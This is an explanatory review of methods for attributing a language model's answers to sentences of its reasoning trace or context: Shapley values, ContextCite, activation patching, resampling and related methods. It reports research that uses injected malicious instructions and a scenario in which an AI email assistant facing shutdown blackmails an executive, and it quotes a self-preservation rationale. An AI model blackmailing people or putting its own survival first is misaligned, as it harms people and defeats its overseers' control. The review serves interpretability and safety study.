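Blending moves the chunk's embeddings part of the way towards a reference input, along the straight line that integrated gradients uses. A mask value *m* sets how far they move, from 1 for the intact chunk to 0 for full replacement. Token positions don't change, and because *m* varies smoothly, the experimenter can search for a good mask by gradient descent. But the information left in the chunk doesn't fall in proportion to *m*. The model might recognize a word fully at *m* = 0.5 and not at all at 0.3, so a score from a single value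 of *m* partly reflects the choice of value. All these variants produce off-distribution input to some degree.

### Two chunks that state the same fact

Repeated facts can make occlusion and DeltaTrace disagree, and they can also make the perturbation methods disagree with one another. Suppose chunks A and B state the same fact, and the answer's log-probability is −0.1 if at least one remains and −3.1 if both are removed. Leave-one-out gives each chunk a score of 0, the same as a sentence unrelated to the answer, even though removing both lowers the log-probability by 3 nats. Long traces repeat results often enough for this to matter.

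Shapley values come from the theory of cooperative games, where they divide a joint payoff among the players. For text, one starts with all the chunks missing and adds them one at a time in a random order, crediting each chunk with the rise in F when it arrives. If A arrives first, it lifts the log-probability from −3.1 to −0.1 and gets 3.0, and B gets 0. If B arrives first, the credits swap. The average over both orders is 1.5 each. In general, for *n* chunks,

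$$\phi_i = \sum_{R} \frac{|R|!\,(n-|R|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[F(R \cup \{i\}) - F(R)\big]$$

where *R* runs over every set of chunks that leaves out *i*, and |*R*| is the number of chunks in it. The scores always add up to the difference between the full text and the text with every chunk missing. The "order" is only the order of adding. In each run, the chunks that are present keep their original sequence.

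A linear model is another way to divide the credit. Let $x_A$ be 1 if A is present and 0 if it is missing, and likewise for B. Fitting

$$\hat F = b + w_A x_A + w_B x_B$$

to all four combinations by least squares, without any penalty on the weights, gives $w_A = w_B = 1.5$ and $b = -2.35$.

| Chunks present | Actual F | Fitted F |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | −0.1 | 0.65 |
| A only | −0.1 | −0.85 |
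| B only | −0.1 | −0.85 |
| Neither | −3.1 | −2.35 |

The weights are reasonable, but the fit is off by 0.75 nats in every row, and its value for the full text is impossible because a log-probability can't exceed zero.

The linear fit and the Shapley value always agree for two chunks but can differ for more. With three copies of the fact, the Shapley value is 1.0 per copy and the fitted weight is 0.75. With ten copies, they are 0.3 and about 0.006. The fitted weight is so small because the fit counts all 1,024 combinations of kept and removed copies equally, and only one combination removes every copy.

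Shapley values can be the same for two sentences that are only useful together as for two copies of one fact. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "Alice is taller than Bob" and "Bob is taller than Charlie", which support the answer "Alice is taller than Charlie" only in combination. If the answer's log-probability is −0.1 with both sentences and −3.1 otherwise, each sentence gets a Shapley value of 1.5, as it did in the case of two copies. Leave-one-out gives each sentence 3.0, because removing either one breaks the argument. A researcher therefore needs both sets of scores to tell duplicates from joint premises.

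The experiments in *TracLLM* show that leave-one-out can do badly when several passages can each produce the same answer. The researchers hid the same malicious instruction five times in a long document, divided the document into 100-word passages, and used each method to find the passages responsible for the wrong answer. On MuSiQue, a dataset of multi-step questions, 17 percent of the passages that leave-one-out picked were malicious, compared with 68 percent for Shapley values from five random orders and 6 percent for a gradient norm. A simpler baseline, which gives the model one passage at a time and scores the answer, reached 94 percent in 4 seconds. The paper's own method had the same precision but took 404 seconds. Each copy of the instruction could produce the wrong answer by itself, so the test favoured the one-passage baseline and was close to the worst case for leave-one-out. The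 baseline would do poorly on a chain of deductions in which no single line is sufficient.

### An early Shapley experiment with GPT-4

The 2023 research post *Shapley Value Attribution in Chain of Thought* applied Shapley values to reasoning that GPT-4 wrote out before answering. Its two experiments differ in scope.

In one experiment, the model solved grade-school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset. For each correct solution, the experimenter picked a random number in the reasoning, replaced it with a random number within 3 of the original, discarded everything after it and had the model rewrite the rest. A model that follows its written steps should usually carry the error through to its answer. GPT-4 still answered correctly in 68 percent of cases and GPT-3.5 in 33 percent, with 100 samples per setting. On problems GPT-4 could solve only by writing out its reasoning, it still answered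 correctly in 65 percent of cases. Since the model generated new text after the edit, this experiment measured reach (c).

The Shapley experiment kept the text fixed except for blanking out numbers with underscores, and measured the effect on the log-probability of each later number. It used Shapley values to handle redundancy. If a model reads the same value in three places and uses the majority value, editing it in one place changes little, but Shapley values give each place a third of the credit. In one example, the model's "3" depended heavily on the "23 − 20" just before it. The post also used entropy to measure how widely the credit was spread. Entropy averaged 0.80 nats for text-davinci-001, an older model, 0.97 for GPT-3.5 and 1.13 for GPT-4, equivalent to an even split among about 2.2, 2.6 and 3.1 numbers.

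Those averages come from a single example, so they can't establish that attribution is more spread out in more capable models. The experimenter also set negative scores to zero and rescaled the rest to sum to 1, which hides whether any number worked against the result. Underscores also move the model away from its normal input, a limitation acknowledged in the post. One commenter suggested that GPT-4 might treat a wrong number as a typo and continue with the number it expected. If so, a correct final answer after the edit would show that the model can repair its reasoning, not that the reasoning had no influence. The models also predate today's reasoning models, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest.

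The experiment covered only numbers because of the compute required. Exact Shapley values need a run for every subset of chunks, which for 144 sentences would be about 2 × 10<sup>43</sup> runs. In practice, researchers average over a sample of random chunk orders, which takes one run per chunk for each order.

### ContextCite

ContextCite needs far fewer runs because it fits a linear model to the results of random removals. Cohen-Wang and colleagues designed it to trace a response back to documents in the prompt. Each run uses a random ablation, which keeps or deletes each sentence of the documents with equal probability, and records the probability *p* of the original response given the remaining text. ContextCite converts *p* to the logit ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which is easier to fit with a linear model because it has no upper or lower limit. It then fits the logits with LASSO, a form of regression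 that penalizes the sum of the absolute weights and so sets many of them to exactly zero. The remaining weights are the attribution scores.

In the redundancy example, the logit rises from −3.05 with neither chunk to 2.25 with either or both, so an unpenalized fit gives each chunk a score of 2.65. If all four combinations occur equally often, ContextCite's penalty lowers each score to 2.61. These scores are larger than the 1.5 found earlier only because the target score has changed.

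In one of the paper's examples, the model answers a question about the weather in Antarctica from a text of 98 sentences, and ContextCite uses 32 ablations. Ordinary regression can't determine 98 weights from 32 runs, but LASSO can if only a few sentences matter. The number of runs LASSO needs grows in proportion to the number of relevant sentences and only logarithmically with the total. In this example, two sentences mattered, and the effect of removing both was close to the sum of their separate effects, so a linear model described the response well.

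Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, with two models. They removed the one, three or five sentences that each method ranked highest and measured the fall in the log-probability of the response. With 32 ablations, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, attention weights, gradient norms and a measure of text similarity. They also compared it with Kernel SHAP, which estimates Shapley values with the same kind of regression but gives more weight to runs that keep nearly all or nearly none of the sentences. ContextCite, which weights all runs equally, found more influential sentences, especially when there were few ablations. When they scored words instead of sentences, the linear model predicted the effect of ablations less well, possibly because words depend on one another more than sentences do.

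To test the linear model, Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest setting aside a few ablations and checking how well the fitted weights predict their effects. They expect the fit to fail when many sentences contain the same information. If a trace states a result ten times, a random ablation removes all ten statements once in 1,024 runs, so 32 runs have about a 3 percent chance of including such a case. The held-out runs would probably miss it too, and the check would then make the fit look better than it is.

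ContextCite also keeps the earlier part of the response fixed when it scores a later statement. If a response reads "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", the age follows from the first sentence, so the document that supplied the birth year may get no score for the second.

The same set of ablations can be used for every statement in the response, because each run gives the probabilities of all the response tokens. This would also be useful for reasoning traces, where a researcher may want to explain many later steps as well as the answer.

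### Smooth masks

Instead of trying removals at random, one can search for the most effective one. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, did this for image classifiers. Their mask *m* gives each pixel a value between 0 and 1, where 1 keeps the pixel and 0 replaces it with a constant colour, noise or a blurred version of the image. They then search for the mask that minimizes

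$$\lambda\,\lVert 1 - m \rVert_1 + f_c\big(\Phi(x; m)\big)$$

Here Φ(*x*; *m*) is the image after masking, and $f_c$ is the classifier's score for the class being explained. The formula rewards a low score and charges λ for each unit of deletion, so the result is a small region whose loss makes the classifier fail. A companion objective looks for the smallest region that preserves the score:

$$\lambda\,\lVert m \rVert_1 - f_c\big(\Phi(x; m)\big)$$

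The two objectives treat redundant chunks differently. If the score is the answer's log-probability, the deletion objective removes both A and B when λ is below 1.5, because the 3-nat drop in score then exceeds the 2λ penalty for two deletions. The preservation objective keeps only one of them, because the other adds nothing, and the choice is arbitrary. The optimization also needs a suitable starting mask. The gradient is almost zero when both chunks are intact, for the same reason that leave-one-out finds no effect. Fong and Vedaldi start from a mask that already suppresses 99 percent of the score.

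An unrestricted search tends to exploit quirks of the network. In one case the mask added sharp patterns to the sky instead of deleting the pole that the classifier had recognized. Fong and Vedaldi therefore penalize differences between neighbouring pixels, compute the mask at low resolution, and shift the image slightly at random during the search so that the mask can't depend on exact positions. The search takes 300 steps of gradient descent. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019) fixes the mask's area in advance, which removes the need to choose λ. Its method finds the best mask of that size, then looks for the smallest area that still produces a chosen output.

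For text, *m* would have one value per token or chunk and blend the embeddings as described above. A smoothness penalty would favour unbroken passages. This would help when a calculation runs over several lines, but it would also give credit to an irrelevant sentence between two important ones. The evidence from images doesn't show whether the safeguards work on embeddings, where the effects of a network's quirks are harder to spot than patterns in the sky of an image.

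### Saving model calls

AttriBoT uses several shortcuts to approximate leave-one-out scores. One is to store the attention keys and values from the full run and reuse them for all the text before the missing chunk. Removing the chunk doesn't change these values, because each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. This roughly halves the computation and changes the scores only by rounding error.

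Its hierarchical shortcut scores whole paragraphs first. With ten paragraphs, it might keep the two highest-scoring ones, join them into a shorter text, and score only their sentences. On HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that draw on several documents, a paragraph's score correlated at 0.97 with the sum of its sentences' scores. But if A and B are in different paragraphs, both paragraphs may score near zero and be dropped. If only B's paragraph is dropped, A becomes the only source of the fact and gets the full 3 nats.

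AttriBoT can also use a smaller model from the same family to score the text that the larger model wrote, for example one with 8 billion parameters in place of one with 70 billion. Liu and colleagues also tried using small models only to discard the lower-scoring half of the sources. The remaining half still contained 90 percent of the important sources, and the large model could then score that half itself. Combined, the shortcuts were sometimes more than 300 times faster than plain leave-one-out. Liu and colleagues tested them on question answering with supplied documents, which does not show whether a small model depends on the same steps of a long trace as a large one.

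TracLLM speeds up the calculation of Shapley values by searching for the *K* most important chunks. It divides the text into groups, computes a Shapley value for each group, keeps the best *K* groups and splits each of them in half, repeating this until every group is a single chunk. With 200 chunks and *K* = 5, it goes through at most six rounds of up to ten groups, or 58 runs for each random order, compared with 200 for scoring all the chunks directly. Wang and colleagues prove that if *K* is at least the number of responsible chunks, the search finds all of them in two cases, when any one of them is enough for the output and when all of them are necessary. Neither case covers a trace that needs two premises, one of which appears twice.

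TracLLM also averages only the largest rises in the score, for instance the top 20 percent, because a chunk often adds nothing in most orders. In the redundancy example, this gives A and B 3.0 each, which makes them easier to find, but their scores then sum to twice the real effect.

### How few calls can leave-one-out need?

Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, prove how many model calls are enough to estimate every leave-one-out value at once, under an assumption about the model. They give each chunk a weight $w_i$ that runs from 0 (present) to 1 (removed). A chunk fades out because all other positions attend to it less and less, and at 1 the result is the same as deletion except that the other tokens keep their positions. The target score becomes a smooth function φ of these weights, with the Taylor expansion

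$$\phi(w) = \phi(0) + \sum_{r \ge 1} T^{(r)}[w, \dots, w]$$

The first-order coefficients $T^{(1)}$ are the gradient, and the higher-order coefficients contain the curvature that the gradient leaves out. Computing all of them is impractical because order *r* has $n^r$ coefficients, so the algorithm takes derivatives of the gradient along random directions. The derivatives along each direction give an unbiased estimate of the higher-order terms for every chunk. The algorithm then removes the chunks whose estimates are likely to be least accurate, one at a time, to measure their effects directly.

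The assumption is called stability. It requires that for every *B* > 0 and every order *r*,

$$\lVert T^{(r)} \rVert_F \le \frac{\alpha(B)}{B^r}$$

where the left side is the square root of the sum of all squared coefficients of order *r*. For the result to be useful, α must not grow with the length of the prompt. Setting *B* = 4 shows what this means: the bound shrinks by a factor of four with each order, so a few orders are enough. And because the sum covers all chunks, a longer prompt can't have ever more chunks with large effects.

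Under this assumption, the algorithm estimates all *n* values to within an error proportional to ε, with 99 percent probability, using a number of calls of order

$$\min\left\{n,\; \frac{\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}}{\varepsilon}\right\}$$

Once *n* is large, the number of calls depends on the desired accuracy, not on the number of chunks. Liaw and colleagues also prove that any method that learns about the model only through such calls can improve on this number by at most a constant factor. The lower bound doesn't cover methods that inspect the network itself.

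A "call" here can take much more computation than an ordinary run, since a sketch computes a gradient and its higher derivatives with complex numbers. The constants in the proof are also large, so an error of at most one sixteenth of α(4), with a 1 percent chance of failure, takes about 19,500 calls. When there are fewer chunks than that, the algorithm removes each chunk in turn, so the guarantee offers no saving for a trace of 144 sentences. The error is also absolute, so chunks with similar scores can change places in the ranking.

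Liaw and colleagues tested the sketches on a small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, with one prompt of 12 chunks, only one of which contained the answer. They measured that chunk's effect directly and sketched the others, using eight sketches per trial. The estimated size of the coefficients fell over the four orders they examined, as stability requires. But four orders on one prompt are weak evidence for a condition that must hold at every order. They call the experiment a proof of concept and say that removing each of the 12 chunks in turn may well be faster.

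## What do attention masking, patching and resampling measure?

Occlusion leaves a gap or filler in the trace. Attention masking, activation patching and resampling avoid this in different ways.

### Attention masking

Bogdan and colleagues used masking to find which sentences in a trace depend on which earlier ones. They ran the model over a stored trace and blocked every later position from attending to one sentence. They did this in all 48 layers and in all 40 attention heads, the attention computations that run in parallel within each layer. At each later token, they measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predictions with and without the block. They then averaged the logarithms of these divergences over the tokens of each later sentence to get one score for each pair of sentences.

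Averaging logarithms favours small changes across a whole sentence over one large change. Suppose that blocking a sentence shifts the prediction of one number in a later sentence by 1 nat and the predictions of the nine other tokens by 0.001 nats each. The ordinary average is about 0.1 nats, but averaging the logarithms and converting back gives about 0.002 nats. A sentence in which all ten tokens shift by 0.01 nats would get a higher score. The method may therefore understate links that consist of copying a single number.

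The method keeps the words of the trace fixed but lets the hidden states after the blocked sentence change, so it has reach (b). Chang's version, which blocks attention only at selected decision points, has reach (a).

Masking needs no filler text and leaves every token in its original position. But the attention weights at each position sum to 1, so if the experimenter masks a sentence before the model computes these weights, the remaining text gets the masked sentence's share. For example, a position that gave 0.5 of its attention to that sentence, and 0.3 and 0.2 to two others, now gives those two 0.6 and 0.4. The score then includes the effect of this extra attention to the other sentences.

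In the trace about the base-16 number 66666, masking revealed links between sentences that were far apart. Sentence 12, a proposal to check the first answer of 20, had a strong effect on sentence 43, which states the new answer of 19. Sentence 43 affected sentence 65, a question about why the two answers differ, and sentence 12 affected sentence 66, a suggestion that leading zeros do not count. A human reader would probably draw the same links, but this is only one trace, which Bogdan and colleagues chose as an illustration.

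### Activation patching

Activation patching takes internal states from one run of a model and inserts them into another. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the usual procedure, which has three runs. In the first, the model processes an original prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the experimenter stores the activations. In the second, the model processes an altered prompt about the Colosseum. In the third, it processes the altered prompt again with one of the stored activations put back. If the third run produces "Paris" and the second does not, the restored activation carried information needed for the answer.

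Zhang and Nanda recommend a contrastive target, here the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Writing this difference as *L*, the score is

$$\frac{L_{\text{patched}} - L_{\text{altered}}}{L_{\text{original}} - L_{\text{altered}}}$$

A score of 1 means that the restored activation brought back the original preference completely, and 0 means that it changed nothing.

In the pens trace, one could change "36" in sentence C to "30" and read the prediction at the point in M where the model repeats the total. Let *L* be the logit of "36" minus the logit of "30". If *L* is 5 in the original run, −5 in the altered run, and 3 after restoring C's original hidden states at one layer, the score is (3 + 5)/(5 + 5) = 0.8.

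The words after C stay fixed, but how much of reach (b) the score captures depends on the layer. Restoring C's embeddings, before the first layer, has the same effect as restoring its text, so the score captures all of reach (b). Restoring C's hidden states after layer 20 misses any information that attention had already carried from the altered sentence to later positions in the first 20 layers. A low score at a high layer may therefore mean that the information had already reached later positions. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) patches the altered and unaltered positions separately at every fifth layer, which can show whether this happened.

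Patching also requires that the two texts match position by position. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* limits its patching to replacements and misspellings that keep the token count the same, because deletions and insertions leave no matching positions. Patching therefore works for a changed number in a trace, but not for a deleted sentence or for two traces that the model wrote separately.

The stored text also causes a problem when the target is the final answer. If C contains 30 but M still contains "36 − 5 = 31", the model will probably answer 31 anyway. The original and altered runs then hardly differ, so the score's denominator is close to zero, which makes the score unstable. The experimenter can choose an earlier target, as in the example, or alter M as well, but altering M means the result no longer concerns C alone.

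The choice of altered run can determine which components look important. Zhang and Nanda compared two common methods, replacing the key words with similar ones and adding strong random noise to their embeddings. On 145 pairs of factual prompts, noise produced a clear peak in measured importance around layer 16 of GPT-2 XL, which suggests the layers near it retrieve the fact. The peak was barely visible with word replacement, and across several settings it was two to five times higher with noise.

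The two choices also picked out different attention heads in a smaller model. One head normally helps the model by detecting that a name has appeared twice, but under noise it seemed to hurt performance. Noise had largely destroyed the attention pattern that the head relies on. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise pushes the model into off-distribution states, and they recommend replacing words with similar ones instead. They call their evidence tentative, and on some arithmetic tasks replacement gave the sharper peaks.

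The choice between "30" and noise as the replacement also changes what patching measures. With "30", both runs state a total number of pens, so hidden states that only record that a total has appeared are the same in both and get no credit. Noise can destroy this information too, so restoring those states can get credit. A patching score for a reasoning step is hard to interpret unless the experimenter reports which replacement the other run used.

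### Resampling

To score a sentence $S_i$, Bogdan and colleagues keep the text before it and have the model generate 100 continuations from that point. Each continuation opens with the model's own replacement, $T_i$, and runs on to an answer. They generate another 100 continuations with $S_i$ in place. A replacement often repeats the original in other words, in which case the continuation doesn't show what happens without the sentence. They therefore keep only the continuations whose replacement differs in meaning, written $T_i \not\approx S_i$, and compare the two distributions of answers:

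$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\text{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A)\,\big]$$

Here $A'$ is the answer after a replacement and $A$ the answer with $S_i$ in place. Bogdan and colleagues call this counterfactual importance. In the pens example, 90 percent of continuations end in "31" with C and 37 percent without it. If all other answers count as one category, the importance of C is

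$$0.37 \ln\frac{0.37}{0.90} + 0.63 \ln\frac{0.63}{0.10} \approx 0.83 \text{ nats}$$

Only the text before the sentence stays fixed, so the score has reach (c).

A small embedding model converts the original sentence and its replacement to vectors, and the two count as different if their cosine similarity is below 0.8, the median for such pairs. About half of all replacements therefore count as different, but the share depends on the type of sentence. Replacements for sentences that state a plan or express doubt often have another meaning, whereas replacements for calculations tend to be much the same as the original. Scores for calculations are therefore based on fewer continuations, and Bogdan and colleagues warn that estimates from fewer than ten are unreliable.

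Sampling noise also raises these scores, because the divergence can't be negative. If two answers are equally likely and a sentence has no effect, two sets of 100 continuations still give an average score of about 0.01 nats. If one set has only ten continuations left, the average is about 0.05 nats. The method also requires a lot of compute. Scoring all 144 sentences of an average trace takes roughly 30 million generated tokens if each continuation is about as long as the text it replaces.

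The experiments used R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, and ten problems from the MATH dataset of competition questions. Bogdan and colleagues chose problems that the model solved between 25 and 75 percent of the time and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each. This range of solve rates suits resampling because if a model gives the same answer in every continuation, every sentence in the trace scores zero, including those that contain the calculation.

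GPT-4o classified 33 percent of the sentences as calculations, 20 percent as recalled facts, 16 percent as plans, and 14 percent as expressions of uncertainty, which include backtracking. Resampling gives greater weight to plans and backtracking, and this pattern also appeared in a smaller model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

Resampling can also link pairs of sentences. The score is the probability that a later sentence appears, in some wording, when the earlier one is present, minus the probability when the model has replaced the earlier one. In one problem, the model must work out how many more 4s than 8s a printer needs for the page numbers of a 488-page book. The probability of a later sentence that starts on the 4s was 0.39 higher when a plan to count the 4s in the units place was present. The sentence that adds up all the 4s lowered the probability of a later check of the 4s by 0.22. Masking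 can't show whether an effect is positive or negative. A sentence that strongly suppresses a later one could therefore rank near the top under masking and at the bottom under resampling, which may be one reason the rank correlation between the two methods is only 0.20.

### A third measure from attention weights

Bogdan and colleagues also tried a measure that involves no intervention. It uses "receiver heads", their term for attention heads that concentrate attention on a few earlier sentences. A sentence's receiver-head score is the average attention it gets from these heads at later sentences, excluding those closest to it. The score had a rank correlation of 0.22 with the sentence's average effect on later sentences under resampling, and 0.19 with its average effect under masking.

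All three correlations are low but consistent. The one between masking and resampling was positive in 19 of the 20 traces, and the one between receiver heads and resampling in 18. A correlation of 0.2 accounts for only about 4 percent of the variation in rank, so researchers can't substitute one measure for another, although Bogdan and colleagues consider the agreement between masking and resampling substantial. The measures also differ for sentences that check earlier work, which get a lot of attention from receiver heads but have low counterfactual importance.

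Bogdan and colleagues tested whether receiver heads matter by switching off 512 of the model's 1,920 heads. Accuracy on 32 problems fell from 64 percent to 28 percent when these were the strongest receiver heads, and to 37 percent when they were other heads from the same layers. This is evidence that receiver heads contribute to reasoning, but it doesn't show that the model's answer depends on the particular sentences they attend to.

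### Ideas that come back

A model can also restore a removed idea several sentences later, and a filter that checks only the replacement sentence won't catch this. Macar and colleagues therefore measure a sentence's resilience. They resample from the sentence and look for one with nearly the same meaning anywhere in the new text. If they find one, they resample again from there, and repeat until no such sentence appears. The number of rounds is the resilience score. They then compute a stricter form of counterfactual importance, using only continuations where the idea never reappears.

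Macar and colleagues tested this on a scenario where a company's AI email assistant learns that it is about to be shut down and that the executive responsible is having an affair. They used 20 traces that ended in blackmail from each of four reasoning models. Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", disappeared after about one to four rounds, the fewest of any type. Their importance under the stricter measure was 0.001 to 0.003 nats, lower than that of sentences that set out a plan. The ordinary measure had given all types similar scores. Macar and colleagues conclude that the statements about survival are probably rationalizations, but they caution that the result doesn't settle whether self-preservation plays a role inside the models.

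The low score for self-preservation is more convincing than the high score for plans. The stricter measure selects continuations by what the model writes later, and a trace that never mentions a plan to threaten the executive will rarely end in a threat, whatever made it go differently. This selection may therefore account for part of the high score for plans. It would tend to raise the self-preservation score too, yet that score stayed close to zero.

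### Hand-made edits

Earlier studies often tested reasoning by inserting sentences that the researchers had written. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences with a particular meaning, such as doubt or an ethical concern, into traces heading towards blackmail or whistleblowing. For resampled insertions, the model generated many candidates from the text up to that point, and the researchers kept those with the intended meaning. They compared these with handwritten sentences, sentences from other models, and sentences the same model had written in another context.

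Resampled insertions had much larger effects on the final decision, in some cases eliminating blackmail or whistleblowing completely. The effects of the other insertions were mostly close to zero. Macar and colleagues also checked how often the text immediately after an insertion carried on as if nothing had happened:

| Source of the inserted sentence | Blackmail | Whistleblowing | MATH problems |
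|---|---|---|---|
| Resampled at that point | 11.4% | 7.1% | 32.3% |
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 14.0% | 9.2% |
| Same model, other context | 27.6% | 17.8% | 22.5% |
| Other model | 26.1% | 25.7% | 24.2% |

The model ignored resampled sentences least often in the decision tasks. The order reversed in mathematics, where it ignored handwritten sentences least often. Macar and colleagues suggest that corrections in mathematics depend less on context.

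The contrast in the decision tasks may also be due to how specific the sentences are. A typical handwritten insertion reads "Actually, I'm not sure about this", which could refer to anything. One resampled sentence reads "However, that's speculative", and it follows a guess about who might have a passcode. Under either explanation, a handwritten edit that has no effect is weak evidence that the reasoning at that point didn't matter, because the model may have ignored the edit.

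### How often do models recover?

A much larger experiment shows how readily reasoning models recover from edits to their reasoning. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) took correct traces from nine open-weight models, cut them off at one of five points, and made one of seven edits. The edits included a false mathematical fact, a wrong step, random characters, a paragraph from Wikipedia and a paraphrase of everything before the cut. Each model then continued each of its own edited traces eight times. The mathematics part alone covered 600 problems and about 1.5 million continuations.

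On logic problems with one wrong step added 30 percent of the way through, eight of the nine models still answered correctly in 94 to 99.8 percent of continuations. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, did so in 63 percent. With five wrong steps, each separated from the next by a paragraph of the model's own reasoning, the other eight models answered correctly in 85 to 99 percent of continuations and the smallest in 46 percent. These rates would probably be lower on harder questions, because the researchers used only problems that every model had already solved.

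Recovery usually takes extra text. A wrong step lengthened the rest of the trace by 9 to 32 percent in eight of the nine models, and a Wikipedia paragraph lengthened it by at least 53 percent in all nine. Models often wrote "Wait" right after the edit. About 15 percent of sentences normally cast doubt on the earlier reasoning, but this share rose sharply after an edit and returned to normal within about five sentences.

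Paraphrasing was the exception: it lowered accuracy more consistently than any other edit, although checks found that it preserved the content in at least 92 percent of sampled traces. Only 8 percent of the sentences after a paraphrase expressed doubt, and in seven of the nine models the rest of the trace became shorter. Von Recum and colleagues think the paraphrase removed the hedging that prompts a model to check itself. Resampling does not measure any effect of the wording alone, because its filter discards replacements that have the same meaning as the original.

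As in the earlier GPT-4 experiment, recovery doesn't show that the original answer was independent of the edited step, because the model can still use the text before the edit to redo the work.

### The True Thinking Score

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, edit the text without letting the model repair it. They cut the trace off right after the step they want to score, add the words "The final result is", and read the probability of the answer that the full trace gave. Instead of deleting anything, they change numbers by small random amounts. Let $p(C, s)$ be the probability with the earlier steps *C* and the step *s* intact, and let a prime mark a version with changed numbers. The True Thinking Score is

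$$\text{TTS}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\big|p(C, s) - p(C, s')\big| + \big|p(C', s) - p(C', s')\big|\Big)$$

The first difference measures whether the step is necessary when the earlier text is intact, and the second measures whether the step can support the answer when the earlier text is wrong.

The second difference is the main addition because it detects steps that repeat earlier work. Suppose a step recalculates a total that the trace has already stated. With the earlier text intact, changing the step might lower the probability of the answer from 0.95 to 0.93. With the earlier text altered, changing the step might lower it from 0.60 to 0.10. The score is ½(0.02 + 0.50) = 0.26, whereas leave-one-out would give only 0.02. If there is only one earlier step and both differences are positive, the score equals the Shapley value.

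Zhao and colleagues call steps with scores near zero "decorative". On MATH problems, nearly 60 percent of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or less, compared with about 35 percent for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30 percent for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Some of these steps appeared to check earlier work. In one example, one of these checks was correct and the earlier numbers were wrong, but the model did not use the check and gave the wrong answer.

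This measurement doesn't establish that these steps are decorative. Forcing an immediate answer removes any influence a step would have through text the model has yet to write. Sentence 13 of the base-16 trace would probably count as decorative because it made no difference to forced answers, although it changed the course of the solution. Early steps in a hard problem are also likely to score low, because the model can't yet give the right answer whether or not the step is correct. Zhao and colleagues do find that later steps score higher on average.

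They also removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps and had the model answer from the rest, which largely preserved accuracy. Accuracy fell quickly when they removed high-scoring steps instead. This shows that the model can answer without many of the low-scoring steps at once, which removing steps one at a time could not show. But because later steps score higher, the remaining half will often include the result itself. Training a 30-billion-parameter model on the shortened traces kept its accuracy on MATH at 88 percent and reduced the average length from 732 to 488 tokens. The paper reports this as a 66 percent reduction, but it is one third.

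### One trace or many?

Resampling and fixed-text methods can give very different scores to a step that the model would write again if it were removed. Suppose the model has to replace "36 − 5 = 31" in the pens trace and writes an equivalent calculation in 97 of 100 continuations. Unless equivalent replacements are filtered out, resampling gives the original sentence a score near zero. Masking the sentence could still sharply lower the probability of "31", because the model may have copied the number from that sentence into its answer.

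Supporters of resampling can point out that it observes the model in normal operation. The recovery experiments show that models detect edits and write objections to them, which fixed-text scoring prevents. If an edit makes the model likely to write "Wait", the stored next word loses probability even if it had nothing to do with the edited content, so the drop can be mistaken for evidence of dependence. Testing whether a stated motive leads a model to blackmail also requires knowing what the model does without that motive, which a single trace can't show.

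Resampling can also detect influences spread across many sentences. Macar and colleagues collected traces in which a model followed a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)" without mentioning it. They copied the opening sentences of each trace into a prompt without the hint, had the model continue 100 times, and repeated this with longer and longer openings. Across 40 questions, the share of hinted answers usually rose gradually, without a jump at any one sentence. A method that removes one sentence at a time might find only small effects in such a trace and miss the overall bias.

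Fixed-text methods are useful for explaining the particular answer a user received. If a model recommends the wrong dose of a drug, an investigator may want to know which passage supplied the figure. The model computed that answer from the trace it wrote, not from others it might have written. Fixed-text methods can identify the passage even if the model would make the same mistake every time, whereas resampling would then give every sentence a score of zero.

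Resampling can also rely on unusual text. If 97 of 100 continuations restore a step, the filtered score depends on the other three, which may be unusual in other ways. The claim that resampling shows normal behaviour is therefore weakest for the steps the model is most likely to write. Fixed-text methods can reduce the problem by using plausible replacements of the same length, as Zhang and Nanda recommend.

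It is not yet known how much unnatural inputs distort fixed-text rankings. The experiments with hand-made edits don't settle this, because in all of them the model went on writing after the edit. The low correlation between masking and resampling doesn't settle it either, because it has several possible causes.

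## How closely do gradient and perturbation rankings match an intervention-based ranking?

The most direct comparison comes from the February 2026 paper in which Chang introduced DRTC, a method that blocks attention at selected points of a trace. Chang ranked the chunks of 24 traces with DRTC and four other methods. Gradient times input came closest to DRTC's ranking, with a median rank correlation of 0.53, while activation patching had almost no correlation with it (0.04). Because the comparison uses DRTC's ranking as the standard, how informative these correlations are depends on how accurate that ranking is.

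### How DRTC scores a chunk

DRTC looks for positions in a finished trace where the model was uncertain, which Chang calls pivots, and tests which earlier chunks influenced the prediction at each one. The pivot score of position *t* is

$$\tilde u_t = H_t + (1 - \text{margin}_t) + 0.5\, S_t$$

Here $H_t$ is the entropy of the model's prediction, which is high when many tokens are plausible, and $\text{margin}_t$ is the difference in probability between the two most likely tokens. $S_t$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the average predictions over the five tokens before $t$ and the five after it, so it is high where the predictions change sharply. The pivots are the eight highest-scoring positions that are at least four tokens apart.

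The three terms have very different ranges. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, entropy can reach 11.9 nats, whereas the margin term can't exceed 1 and the weighted divergence can't exceed 0.35. Entropy will therefore usually determine which positions become pivots. High entropy may mark a choice between two strategies or just a choice of wording, such as "So" or "Then".

Each pivot $\tau_k$ gets a weight:

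$$u_k = \frac{\exp(\tilde u_{\tau_k})}{\sum_{j} \exp(\tilde u_{\tau_j})}$$

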